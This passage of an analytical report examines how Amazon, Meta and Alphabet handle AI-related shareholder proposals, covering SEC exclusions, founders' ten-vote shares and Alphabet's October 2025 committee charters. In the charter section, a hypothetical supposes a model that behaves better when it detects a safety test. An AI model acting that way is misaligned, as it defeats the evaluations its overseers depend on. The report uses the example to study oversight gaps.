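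The other three contested proposals that reached the ballot dealt with plastic packaging, advertising and warehouse working conditions. SEC staff review restored some proposals to the ballot, but the staff sided with Amazon on a proposal to consider holding Bitcoin, which they considered ordinary business. They also let Amazon exclude a proposal from the New York City Carpenters Pension Fund because of a minor paperwork error. Shareholders must offer to meet the company on at least two dates between 10 and 30 days after filing, and one of the fund's two dates was nine days after, according to the correspondence published by the SEC (2025). The fund did not correct this after Amazon pointed it out.

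### Amazon's seven notices in 2026

Amazon filed seven notices in 2026 that it intended to exclude shareholder proposals, and none of those proposals reached a vote. Grogan-Fenn (2026) reported in *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* that they came from both supporters and opponents of environmental and social causes, and their subjects included lobbying, plastics and human rights.

One proposal, from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, was about AI. It asked Amazon's board to report on whether the company's sales of AI and cloud services matched its Responsible AI Approach, a set of priorities that includes fairness, privacy and safety. The group objected to Amazon's cloud contract with Israel, its work for US immigration authorities, and facial recognition in its Ring doorbell cameras. *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, an entry in a database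 run by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), gives the proposal's full text.

Amazon excluded the proposal on the resubmission ground. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported that the same group's 2024 proposal, which asked whether Amazon's technology contracts contributed to human rights violations, won 16.8 percent of the vote. That is enough to resubmit a proposal after one or two votes but not after three or more, so Amazon's case depended on treating several earlier proposals as substantially the same as the new one.

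Amazon had a reasonable argument, because the group had raised similar concerns about government customers before. The group could have replied that comparing AI sales with a company's own AI policy was a new request. Under the old system, the staff would have considered both arguments. In 2026, Amazon sent its letter on January 19 and received a letter of no objection by January 30. The year before, the staff took from January 20 to April 4 to decide on the data center proposal.

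In April 2026, five groups, including SOC Investment Group and Oxfam America, urged Amazon shareholders to vote against four directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). All four, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, were current or former members of the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The groups said the directors had improperly excluded proposals and failed to engage with the people who filed them.

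Amazon rejected similar criticism. It said its process was the same as in earlier years, that it had explored withdrawals where possible, and that it had excluded proposals only after reviewing the SEC's rules, earlier staff guidance and court decisions. It also said it files more notices because it receives more proposals than other large companies. This may all be true, but even if Amazon's process was identical in both years, the SEC's staff could overrule the result in 2025.

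### Why the two seasons do not prove cause

Glass Lewis concluded that the absence of SEC review appeared to have significantly affected Amazon's ballot. The counts make this plausible. In 2025, a third of the proposals Amazon challenged went to a vote. If each of the seven it challenged in 2026 had independently had the same chance, the probability that none would reach the ballot would have been about 6 percent.

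But the proposals differed, and so did Amazon's reasons for excluding them. Amazon excluded two of the seven, the AI proposal and a plastic packaging proposal from As You Sow, because of low support in earlier votes. Grogan-Fenn thought the staff might well have accepted this reason, since low support is much less open to dispute than micromanagement. The staff had made Amazon print a packaging proposal in 2025, but that does not show they would have rejected an exclusion in 2026 based on vote counts.

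Amazon also had a precedent for excluding the human rights proposal. Mueller noted in a letter published by the SEC (2026) that SEC staff had let the company exclude a narrower request, about freedom of association and collective bargaining, from some of the same investors the year before.

The lobbying proposal was the best candidate for one that the staff might have kept on the ballot. Similar proposals at Amazon had won at least 23.5 percent of the vote every year from 2020 to 2024, including 47 percent in 2022. Amazon called the 2026 version micromanagement. But the staff had let five other companies exclude lobbying proposals in March 2025, so it might have let Amazon exclude this one too.

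Amazon also did not use its new freedom against every AI proposal it disliked. The data center proposal it had tried to exclude in 2025 returned to the ballot in 2026. Amazon may have accepted the staff's earlier decision, or may have worried that excluding a proposal the staff had already protected would invite a lawsuit. Alphabet filed one notice in each year, and Meta filed two in the first year and none in the second, so there was no general rush among the largest technology companies to exclude proposals.

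To isolate the effect of staff review, researchers would need to compare similar proposals at many companies under both systems. This comparison covers only two seasons at one company, so a change in who filed, how they worded their proposals or what Amazon's lawyers advised could have produced the same numbers.

### AI proposals on Amazon's ballot

Even the AI proposals that reached Amazon's shareholders all lost. In 2024, a request for the board to create a committee of independent directors to address AI risks received about 10 percent of the vote, according to Actuarial Post's *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address concerns over AI*. PensionBee, a UK pension provider, found that 45 percent of the customers it surveyed supported the idea. Its customers are not a representative sample of Amazon's investors, but savers' views may differ from those of the fund managers who usually vote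 on their behalf.

The committee proposed at Amazon would have put AI risk permanently on the formal agenda of a board body, which a one-time report would not. The proposal received much less support than the request for a report at Apple. The two votes are only loosely comparable because the companies and the proponents' arguments differed, but investors are often more willing to request information than to tell a board how to organize itself.

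In 2025, a proposal from the AFL-CIO's funds asked Amazon for an independent assessment of its board's oversight of human rights risks from AI. A union organizer quoted by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) focused on AI-powered robots and algorithms that set warehouse production quotas. The supporting statement, in PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, also mentioned a reported military contract to analyze drone footage. The proposal won more than 10 percent of the vote, while the data center proposal won 20.1 percent in 2025 and 18.4 percent in 2026.

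Founder control does not explain these defeats. Grogan-Fenn noted that Jeff Bezos holds a little over 9 percent of Amazon's shares, so none of these proposals would have passed even if he had switched all his votes to support them.

The advocacy group United for Respect (2026) proposed that Amazon create an advisory council on AI and automation, made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline workers, to review systems used in decisions such as hiring, scheduling and firing. ICCR's *Amazon Floor Proposal Memo in Support* (2026) identifies this as a floor proposal, meaning that a shareholder raised it at the meeting instead of having it printed on the company's ballot. Most investors vote by proxy beforehand, so the 0.001 percent of the vote it received probably reflects how few could vote for it rather than investors' opinion of it. Glass Lewis nevertheless cited the result as evidence that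 investors are reluctant to override the board on AI governance.

### Data, labor and energy rather than catastrophe

None of the three AI proposals that Apple and Amazon tried to exclude was about catastrophic risk, in the sense of losing control of an AI system or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. At Apple, the AFL-CIO raised jobs, privacy, copyright and false information. At Amazon, Cunningham and the other filers asked about energy and emissions. The Baptist group came closest to severe harm by citing an investigation that linked Amazon's cloud to airstrikes that killed civilians, but it was concerned with how customers used the technology, not whether the technology was safe to build.

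Proposals that companies did not exclude had a similar focus. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, wanted Amazon to report on the risks of using other people's data improperly to develop AI. *Amazon Proposal 2025* (2025) includes risks to "public welfare" among these, but its subject is still data. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* has a more alarming headline, but it describes proposals at Alphabet and Meta that asked for reports on AI-generated misinformation.

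Apple and Amazon did not use these exclusions to stop shareholders from voting on catastrophic AI risk, because the people who filed the proposals had not asked about it. Many of them represented unions, religious investors or climate campaigns, and they pursued the issues those groups already worked on. The broadest request was for the 2024 committee at Amazon, which could have considered severe risks among other issues, but shareholders voted it down. Other investors may have wanted to raise catastrophic risk and decided that a proposal had no chance, but a list of exclusion notices does not show how many did.

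## Founder voting control at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet rarely try to keep shareholder proposals off their ballots, perhaps because their founders have enough votes to defeat any proposal. Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8 percent of the voting power at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 52.9 percent at Alphabet's in June, according to Glass Lewis. The founders own less than 20 percent of the economic value at each company.

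### Ten votes per share

Both companies have Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the filing in which a listed company reports its vote counts, lists 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares at the meeting. The Class B shares carried 3.42 billion votes, almost twice as many as the Class A shares. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post that uses the ownership figures in Meta's proxy statement, reports that Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares. If his votes come almost entirely from those shares, he owns about 13 percent of the company's shares.

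Alphabet also has non-voting Class C shares. It pays employees in Class C stock, so it can issue hundreds of millions of new shares without reducing the founders' voting power. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, calculates that Class B makes up 6.9 percent of the shares and 58.9 percent of the votes. It puts Page's voting power at 27.4 percent and Brin's at 25.3 percent, a total slightly below Glass Lewis's figure.

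Zuckerberg can defeat a shareholder proposal at Meta on his own, but Page and Brin have to vote together to be sure of defeating one at Alphabet. If Brin had switched sides in 2026, a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote would have passed with about 60 percent of the vote. A proposal for a report on the data Alphabet uses to train AI would still have failed, with about 41 percent.

### Estimating independent support

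Neither company publishes vote results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how independent shareholders voted. Suppose the founders hold a fraction f of the votes and a proposal receives a fraction s. If the founders vote no, all the yes votes come from independent shareholders, who hold 1 − f of the total, so support among them is s/(1 − f).

At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the AI data proposal received 12.3 percent of the vote, and the proposal for one vote per share received 31.2 percent. Shareholders other than the founders hold 47.1 percent of the votes. If the founders opposed both proposals, support among the other shareholders was about 26 percent for the first and 66 percent for the second. At Meta, similar proposals received 10.2 and 26.5 percent, or about 26 and 68 percent when the founder's votes are excluded in the same way.

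These estimates are minimums because f is the founders' share of all votes that shareholders could cast. Founders vote and many small investors do not, so the founders' share of the votes cast is higher. Zuckerberg held 60.8 percent of Meta's voting power but cast about 69 percent of the votes for and against the AI data proposal. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that the proposal had 32.9 percent support without his votes. The same method gives about 31 percent at Alphabet.

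The vote counts also confirm that the founders did not support these proposals. Meta's AI data proposal received 504 million votes in favor and 18 million abstentions, while Zuckerberg had 3.4 billion votes, so he must have voted no unless he split his shares. Page and Brin each had more than 3.5 billion votes, but Alphabet's AI data proposal received 1.5 billion in favor.

Some published estimates are higher. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts outside shareholders' support for one vote per share at 96 percent, but it assumes that every Class B holder voted no, including people other than the founders. Excluding only Page and Brin's votes, support was about 79 percent.

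A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks Meta to disclose separate results for shares with one vote and shares with more than one, starting in 2027, which would make such estimates unnecessary. It received 20 percent of the vote in 2026, or about 65 percent without Zuckerberg's votes. The disclosure would show how often his votes decide the result, as they did on this proposal.

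### If the founders had one vote per share

Excluding the founders' votes is a good way to learn what other investors think. A fairer test of what the dual-class structure changes is to give the founders voting power equal to their economic stake, because they own stock and would vote it under any system.

If Alphabet's founders had 20 percent of the votes, Glass Lewis's ceiling, and voted no, the other shareholders would have 80 percent. The one-vote proposal, with at least 66 percent support among those shareholders, would pass with about 53 percent of all votes. The AI data proposal would fail with about 21 percent.

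The companies' vote counts allow a closer estimate. The table's third column leaves out the founders' votes, and the fourth counts their shares at one vote each instead of ten.

| Proposal | Reported support | Without founders' votes | Founders at one vote per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2024: report on AI misinformation | 16.7% | 54% | 44% |
| Meta 2026: report on AI data | 10.2% | 33% | 27% |
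| Meta 2026: publish results by share class | 20.1% | 65% | 53% |
| Meta 2026: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% | 70% |
| Alphabet 2026: report on AI data | 12.3% | 31% | 27% |
| Alphabet 2026: one vote per share | 31.2% | 79% | 68% |

Founder control defeated the proposals about voting rights, but the AI proposals would have failed even without it. The 2024 misinformation proposal at Meta came closest to passing. It was for an annual report on the risks to Meta's business and to "public welfare" from the company's role in spreading false information made with generative AI (Fortune, 2024).

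Open MIC, which filed the proposal with two other groups, announced in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* that 53.6 percent of independent shareholders had voted for it. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) supports that figure if all Class B votes are excluded. (The filing gives 3.45 billion as the number of Class B shares, but this is the number of votes.) Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) raises the figure to 56.3 percent by also excluding a few other insiders, and reports 45.7 percent for a similar proposal at Alphabet.

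Most of Meta's other investors therefore wanted the misinformation report, but Zuckerberg's stake would have been enough to defeat the proposal even if every share had carried one vote. The proposal would have passed only under a rule that excluded his votes, and Delaware's checks on controlling shareholders do not cover requests for a report.

These calculations assume that everyone else would have voted the same way. Some fund managers may support proposals at Meta and Alphabet because they know the proposals will fail, so they can express dissatisfaction at little risk. They might be more cautious if their votes could decide the result. But investors who now consider a campaign hopeless might start one, and a board that feared losing might negotiate, as Disney did with the AFL-CIO. Class C holders, who own 45 percent of Alphabet's shares, might also get a vote under a full reform, and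 nobody knows how they would vote.

All of these proposals were advisory, so even a majority would not have bound either company.

### How founder votes keep proposals from returning

Founder votes have a greater effect on whether shareholders can resubmit AI proposals. Under the SEC's resubmission rule, a company can exclude a proposal that has had two recent votes if the latest received less than 15 percent support. Alphabet's AI data proposal received 12.4 percent in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, and 12.3 percent in 2026. A similar proposal at Meta received 9.9 percent in 2025, based on the counts in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), and 10.2 percent in 2026.

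Both companies can therefore exclude the proposal in 2027. If the founders had one vote per share, the proposal would have received about 27 percent of the vote at each company, above even the 25 percent threshold that applies after three or more votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says Alphabet's proposal qualifies to return in 2027, but the paper wrongly applies the 15 percent threshold only after three votes.

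Solving the formula for independent support shows how much a proposal needs to survive. If the threshold is t and the founders cast a fraction f of the votes, all against, independent support must be at least t/(1 − f). The requirements below use f from the votes cast on the AI data proposals in 2026.

| Recent votes on the subject | Threshold in the rule | Independent support needed at Meta | Independent support needed at Alphabet |
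|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| Two | 15% | 48% | 38% |
| Three or more | 25% | 81% | 64% |

After a third vote at Meta, a proposal could miss the threshold for resubmission even if four out of five independent votes supported it. A proposal at Meta for one vote per share received 85 percent of independent votes in 2026 and cleared the threshold by only 1.5 percentage points. No AI proposal at either company has come near that level of independent support.

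Other AI proposals face the same problem. Alphabet shareholders voted on proposals about AI misinformation in 2024 and 2026, and support fell from 17.6 percent to 9.3 percent. Excluding the founders' votes, the 2026 proposal received about 24 percent. Alphabet could argue that the two proposals were substantially the same, although the first asked for an annual risk report and the second for an outside assessment of what more the company could do. A proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee formal oversight of AI received 3.7 percent, below even the lowest threshold, but more than 9 percent excluding the founders' votes.

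Meta and Alphabet exclude so few proposals that both may allow the AI data proposal to return despite its low vote totals. If they do exclude it, those totals will make the decision hard to challenge.

If the SEC rescinds its shareholder proposal rule, the rule's thresholds will disappear, but so will shareholders' federal right to have their proposals included in company proxy statements. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026). Investors have less leverage to get the same promise from a founder-controlled company, because they cannot credibly threaten to vote out its directors.

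In 2026, for example, Meta director John Elkann won election with 82.7 percent of the vote, but *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he had only 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had attended fewer than 75 percent of his board and committee meetings, which may explain the opposition. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a director who received less than half the vote would face serious pressure to leave.

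Zuckerberg's votes have also determined how often other shareholders can vote on executive pay. In 2025, Meta asked shareholders whether to hold advisory votes on pay every one, two or three years. The three-year option won with 3.54 billion votes, at a meeting where Class B shares carried 3.43 billion. If all the Class B votes went to that option, more than 90 percent of the remaining votes favored an annual vote. The board adopted the three-year schedule. This vote did not concern AI, but it shows how a founder's votes can keep a matter off the agenda in most years.

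### Why support for AI proposals fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Founder control can explain why support was low at Alphabet and Meta, but not why it fell. Meta had about 345 million Class B shares at its 2024 meeting and 342 million at its 2026 meeting, so the number of votes Zuckerberg controlled barely changed.

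The fall may also be smaller than those averages suggest. Meta reported 16.7 percent support for its 2024 misinformation proposal and 14.5 percent for one on AI-driven advertising. The vote counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) work out to 17.6 percent for misinformation, 18.6 percent for AI-driven advertising and 7.4 percent for board oversight of AI. None of the five reached 21.4 percent, and neither did Amazon's proposal for an AI committee. Glass Lewis also counts proposals that are only indirectly about AI, so its 2024 average probably includes some popular ones at Amazon.

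The five proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2024 averaged about 15 percent support, and the six in 2026 that explicitly concerned AI averaged about 7 percent. Support still fell by about half in this comparison, rather than by two-thirds.

Average support fell partly because the mix of proposals changed. The number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026, and some of the new ones had very little support. A proposal on Alphabet's water use for AI received 1.5 percent. If Glass Lewis included the Amazon worker council proposal, which shareholders could barely vote on, that proposal alone would have lowered average support across ten proposals by almost a percentage point. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the AI data proposal held steady at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta.

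Investors also became less willing to support social proposals in general. At Meta, support for a proposal requesting a report on child safety fell from 18.5 percent in 2024 to 13.4 percent in 2025. Support for a proposal to adopt one vote per share fell by only half a percentage point over the same period, so investors had not simply become more loyal to management.

Microsoft, by comparison, has one class of common stock and no controlling founder. Its *Form 8-K* for the December 2023 meeting reported 21.2 percent support for a report on AI misinformation. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) reported 18.7 percent support for a proposal on the same subject and 36.2 percent for a new proposal on how the company obtains AI training data. A year later, Microsoft (2025) reported 13.4 percent support for a proposal on AI data.

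Support for the AI data proposal at Microsoft fell by 23 points in one year, too much to blame on the general mood. Support for another Microsoft proposal, about data centers in countries with poor human rights records, fell by less than five points over the same year, from 32.0 to 27.5 percent. Changes in the wording of the AI data proposal, or in the advice that large fund managers received, could have had a much greater effect, but the vote counts don't show the cause. Microsoft can now exclude the AI data proposal under the 15 percent threshold if its two versions count as substantially the same, even though no founder voted against it.

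Investors may also have decided that companies already disclose enough. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposed AI proposals by citing the company's annual report on responsible AI, its published principles and the technical documents it releases with its models. This is a reasonable argument against another general report. It would also explain why investors remain more interested in specific problems, though nobody has shown that this argument changed their votes.

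Glass Lewis's explanation is that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some of the evidence fits. In 2025, a proposal on whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from using its technology to violate human rights won 26.3 percent support from shareholders. It will be on the ballot again on December 8, 2026, with filers who hold more than $300 million of stock, up from $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The document also quotes a Catholic sister who said her congregation's proposal for a human rights assessment at the data analytics company Palantir won 56 percent of non-insider votes.

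The Microsoft comparison is also a reason for some caution about estimates of independent support. Investors other than the founders gave the AI data proposals at Meta and Alphabet more than 30 percent support in 2026, but Microsoft's shareholders gave a similar proposal 13.4 percent six months earlier. Investors may be more concerned about how Meta and Alphabet use data. They may also be using AI proposals to protest against companies where they have little power, in which case support would fall if the founders lost control.

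### The case for founder control

When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin told investors that the share structure would protect the company's ability to innovate and pursue long-term projects at the expense of short-term results. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the board still defends the structure, arguing that it gives the company strategic flexibility and that shareholders have other safeguards.

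Research on dual-class companies gives this argument limited support. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that these companies tend to start out with higher valuations than comparable single-class companies, but that the advantage fades as they age. This fits the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early on. Google has been public for 22 years and Meta for 14, so the finding is less favorable to them than to a newly listed company.

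Other studies examine the gap between insiders' economic stake and their voting power. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that US dual-class companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more voting power. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that a wider gap was associated with higher chief executive pay and more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds about 13 percent of the shares and 61 percent of the votes.

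All three studies measure whether shareholders gain or lose money. A company could be an excellent investment and still build dangerous AI, or lose value because it delayed a profitable model to test it properly. The studies therefore provide good evidence about the financial costs of founder control but almost none about its effect on safety.

Founder control could make AI safer if the founder is willing to put safety ahead of profit. Suppose a company finds a serious flaw in a model and the founder wants to delay its release for a year, at a cost of $20 billion. Angry investors could threaten to replace the directors at a company with one vote per share, but at Meta they could not win that vote without Zuckerberg.

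Ten-vote shares protect a founder who delays releasing a flawed model, but they don't give the founder a reason to delay. They also protect a founder who releases the model despite the flaw, because independent shareholders who object cannot replace the board. A founder whose fortune is mostly in the company's stock has a strong financial reason to release it. Competition and the need to keep employees who are paid in stock add to the pressure, and ten-vote shares remove neither.

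The ballots contain no sign that the founders have needed their voting control to be cautious about AI. None of the proposals that Meta shareholders voted on from 2024 to 2026, or that Alphabet shareholders voted on in 2024 and 2026, asked the company to release AI faster or spend less on safety. The AI proposals that the founders voted down asked for more disclosure or oversight. Investors can press for speed privately or by selling their stock, so such pressure may exist without appearing on a ballot. But at Alphabet, the founders' control has so far protected a rapid expansion rather than a costly delay. The company's capital spending rose 74 percent in 2025, to $91.4 billion, much of it for AI.

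## Alphabet's committee charters and responsibility for AI risk

Alphabet's founders can defeat any shareholder request for more oversight of AI, but the directors still have to decide which of them will oversee which risks, and they set this out in committee charters. The charters of the two committees that handle most of Alphabet's risks do not mention AI, and since October 2025 they have not mentioned human rights either.

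### One charter becomes two

Until October 2025, a single Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw most of Alphabet's risks. Its charter, quoted in a shareholder proposal published by ICCR (2023), listed ten kinds of risk, including competition, data privacy, sustainability and "civil and human rights". The committee's oversight would therefore have covered a Google hiring tool that rejected disabled applicants, even in a country where that was legal.

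On October 22, 2025, Alphabet's board divided this work between its Audit Committee and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The *Audit Committee Charter* now covers finance and the reliability and capacity of the company's infrastructure. The new committee's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, covers "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and compliance with the law.

| Subject | Charter until October 2025 | Charters since October 2025 |
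|---|---|---|
| Finance | Named | Audit Committee |
| Legal and reputational risk | Named | Risk and Compliance Committee |
| Data privacy and security | Named | Not named; the full board oversees it |
| Competition | Named | Not named, but part of legal compliance |
| Civil and human rights | Named | Not named |
| Sustainability | Named | Not named |
| AI | Not named | Not named |

The board may not have singled out human rights, since it also removed sustainability and competition from the list, even though competition was the subject of the lawsuit that led to the new committee. The lawyers may simply have preferred shorter charters. Alphabet gave no reason for the deletion when it replied to shareholders who objected.

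Suppose Google finds three problems with an AI model. The data centers running it are close to overloading, the model breaks a European rule on AI, and it has learned to behave better when it detects a safety test. Alphabet's Audit Committee is responsible for the first problem, and its Risk and Compliance Committee for the second. The third breaks no law, so it reaches a committee only if someone decides that it counts as an operational or reputational risk.

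The new committee's charter lets it take up any topic that it or the board chooses, including AI, and states that its "responsibilities should remain flexible in order to best respond to changing circumstances". But another clause excludes matters "for which other Board committees or the Board provide direct oversight". In its 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet told shareholders that the entire board, rather than a single committee, oversees AI. Read literally, the clause would then relieve the committee of responsibility for AI. Alphabet seems to read it more loosely, because it also said that the committee helps to oversee AI risks "as needed". It did not specify who decides when the committee's help is needed.

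Some of the committee's duties are firmer. It must meet at least four times a year, keep minutes and review what Alphabet tells investors about its risks. Alphabet has acknowledged that its AI work could lead to discrimination, inaccuracies and privacy violations, so the committee should at least read about AI when it reviews these disclosures. It can investigate any matter with full access to the company's records and employees, and hire its own experts. However, the charter gives it no power to stop a product release, only to report to the board and make recommendations.

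The new arrangement gives risk its own meetings and minutes but adds no directors to oversee it. The committee met once in 2025. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, are also the three members of the Audit Committee, which met 13 times that year. Washington also chairs the compensation committee and is president of the software company Salesforce.

The committee relies largely on managers for information, and they report to it "as necessary or appropriate". Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, oversees the teams responsible for AI safety policy, law, risk and compliance. Google DeepMind, the subsidiary that develops Google's most advanced models, has safety councils made up of its own staff. These councils are part of management, and the committee's charter does not require them to bring their concerns to directors. Managers responsible for risk can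 contact the committee directly at any time, which would help if they disagreed with their superiors and were willing to bypass them.

### Two requests to name AI

In 2024, investors led by the Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund asked Alphabet to make its Audit and Compliance Committee explicitly responsible for AI. They also wanted the committee to ensure that managers fully carried out the company's AI Principles, public commitments first published in 2018. They cited press reports that Google was testing AI tools to give people life advice and had connected its Bard chatbot to users' email even though Bard behaved erratically. The proposal received 7.4 percent of the vote, according to PRI.

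Alphabet (2024) answered that AI was "already subsumed" in the charter's broad categories. It said that its Audit Committee regularly received reports on AI, and that whether the charter mentioned a subject did not indicate how much time the committee spent on it.

The board took a different view of charter wording elsewhere in the same proxy statement. When it opposed a proposal for an assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, it assured shareholders that its oversight was effective and noted that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified" in the committee's charter. Shareholders who found the charter's wording reassuring in 2024 had good reason for concern when the subject was deleted from it a year later.

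The 2026 proposal responded to that deletion. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, together with other investors. They wanted the Audit Committee's charter to cover the responsible development of AI and its risks to human rights, and the committee to discuss significant matters with the full board.

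SHARE (2026) argued that removing human rights from a committee charter had left no committee clearly responsible for them just as AI was becoming central to the business. It cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and settlements by Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged harm to minors. According to the proposal, waiting for a lawsuit or a regulator to force changes can cost more than making them early.

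Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, arguing mainly that AI was too important and too widespread to assign to one committee. It also said that the full board regularly and extensively discussed AI strategy, that broad charters let committees adapt as risks change, and that its directors had exceptional technical expertise.

The first argument is strong. A technology that could determine the company's future deserves the attention of all ten directors, and some of them might pay less attention if a committee had the job. But the full board would still have dealt with AI under the proposal, which asked the committee to bring important matters to it. A board can also discuss AI strategy by talking mostly about how quickly to build data centers. Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025, and its chair, John Hennessy, develops the agendas. A duty named in the charter would require the committee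 to consider AI's dangers even in a year when neither Hennessy nor the managers thought to raise them.

### Why few investors agreed

The 2026 proposal received 3.7 percent of the vote, about half the earlier proposal's share. Support was low even when Page and Brin's votes are excluded, so founder control is not the main reason for the poor result.

One problem with the proposal was its choice of committee. In 2024 the Audit and Compliance Committee was the obvious one to oversee AI, since it already handled legal, reputational and human rights risks. By 2026 the Audit Committee was responsible mainly for finance and infrastructure, and it met 13 times a year, so it probably had plenty of work already. An investor who wanted a committee to oversee AI could reasonably have preferred the new committee. The choice would have made little difference to the directors' workload, however, since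 the same three people sit on both.

The new committee also gave investors a reason to wait. It was less than eight months old when they voted, and they had little evidence of whether it would do the job without further instructions.

Some investors may have thought the change would be harmless but unnecessary. The fund manager EdenTree supported the 2024 proposal because it would formalize work the Audit Committee was already doing, but an opponent could have cited the same fact as a reason to vote no. As at Apple and Amazon, a request for information also did better than a request to reorganize the board. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the proposal for a report on AI data got more than three times as many votes as the one on committee oversight.

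The 2026 proposal criticizes the wording of the October 2025 charters, so it must have been written after Alphabet's board created the Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is therefore wrong to treat the committee's creation as a sign that the proposal influenced the company before the vote.

### The duty to monitor

Directors' duty of loyalty includes a duty to monitor the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information, including information about whether the company is obeying the law.

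The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then deliberately ignoring its reports. In both cases shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these claims fail.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision by the same court, is a rare case in which shareholders got past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received several alarming test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that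 this was not enough, because food safety was critical to a company whose only product was ice cream.

Directors' duty to monitor is much weaker for risks that the law does not cover, which makes *Marchand* harder to apply to AI. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had breached this duty by overlooking the danger of subprime mortgages. The court treated their failure to see the danger as a bad business judgment. A company that earns its money from AI models and has no way for its directors to hear about dangerous ones looks a lot like Blue Bell, but food safety laws already applied to Blue Bell.

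The duty will cover more of AI's dangers as governments regulate more of what AI companies do. But it lets the board choose how to monitor those dangers. Regular reports to all the directors could satisfy it, even if no charter mentions AI.

### What the antitrust lawsuit changed

In 2021, two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's leaders for failing to monitor the company's antitrust risks. They filed a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, typically against the people who run it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the defendants included Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai.

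The funds first used a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect certain company records. Through it they obtained board materials and committee presentations and based their complaint on them, according to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Committee minutes are private, but they can become evidence if shareholders have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing.

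At a hearing recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), the funds' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, described two kinds of failure. Some warnings reached the board and had no effect. Its minutes mentioned a European complaint about Google's exclusive search contracts, and Coughlin said that Google was fined billions of dollars "and nothing changes". In other cases, product teams made advertising deals that were profitable for their own divisions, and nobody told the board that the deals might be illegal.

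This is one side's account of a case that never went to trial, but it is a useful warning for anyone who wants a committee charter to cover AI. A charter can help with the second failure by requiring someone to report. It helps much less with the first, because directors can receive a report, record it in the minutes and do nothing more.

The two sides settled in 2025. Alphabet agreed to create the Risk and Compliance Committee, maintain two committees of senior managers, centralize its compliance work and spend $500 million on these measures within ten years. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the company would probably have spent far more than that anyway, because it had already spent $78 million in 2024 on its central compliance program, which was only part of its total spending on compliance. She also thought that government investigations, rather than the lawsuit, had probably caused many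 of the management reforms.

Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Lin that the board committee, by contrast, was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and had been a bigger fight than the money. Coughlin said they had argued about it for a year and a half. Both lawyers wanted Lin to approve the settlement, so they had a reason to exaggerate what it had achieved. But Feldman was admitting that his client would not otherwise have agreed to the committee, and the timing supports him. Lin entered the final judgment on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). The board adopted the new charters the same day.

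In his letter to shareholders in the 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy described the committee as reflecting the board's commitment to robust oversight and did not mention the lawsuit.

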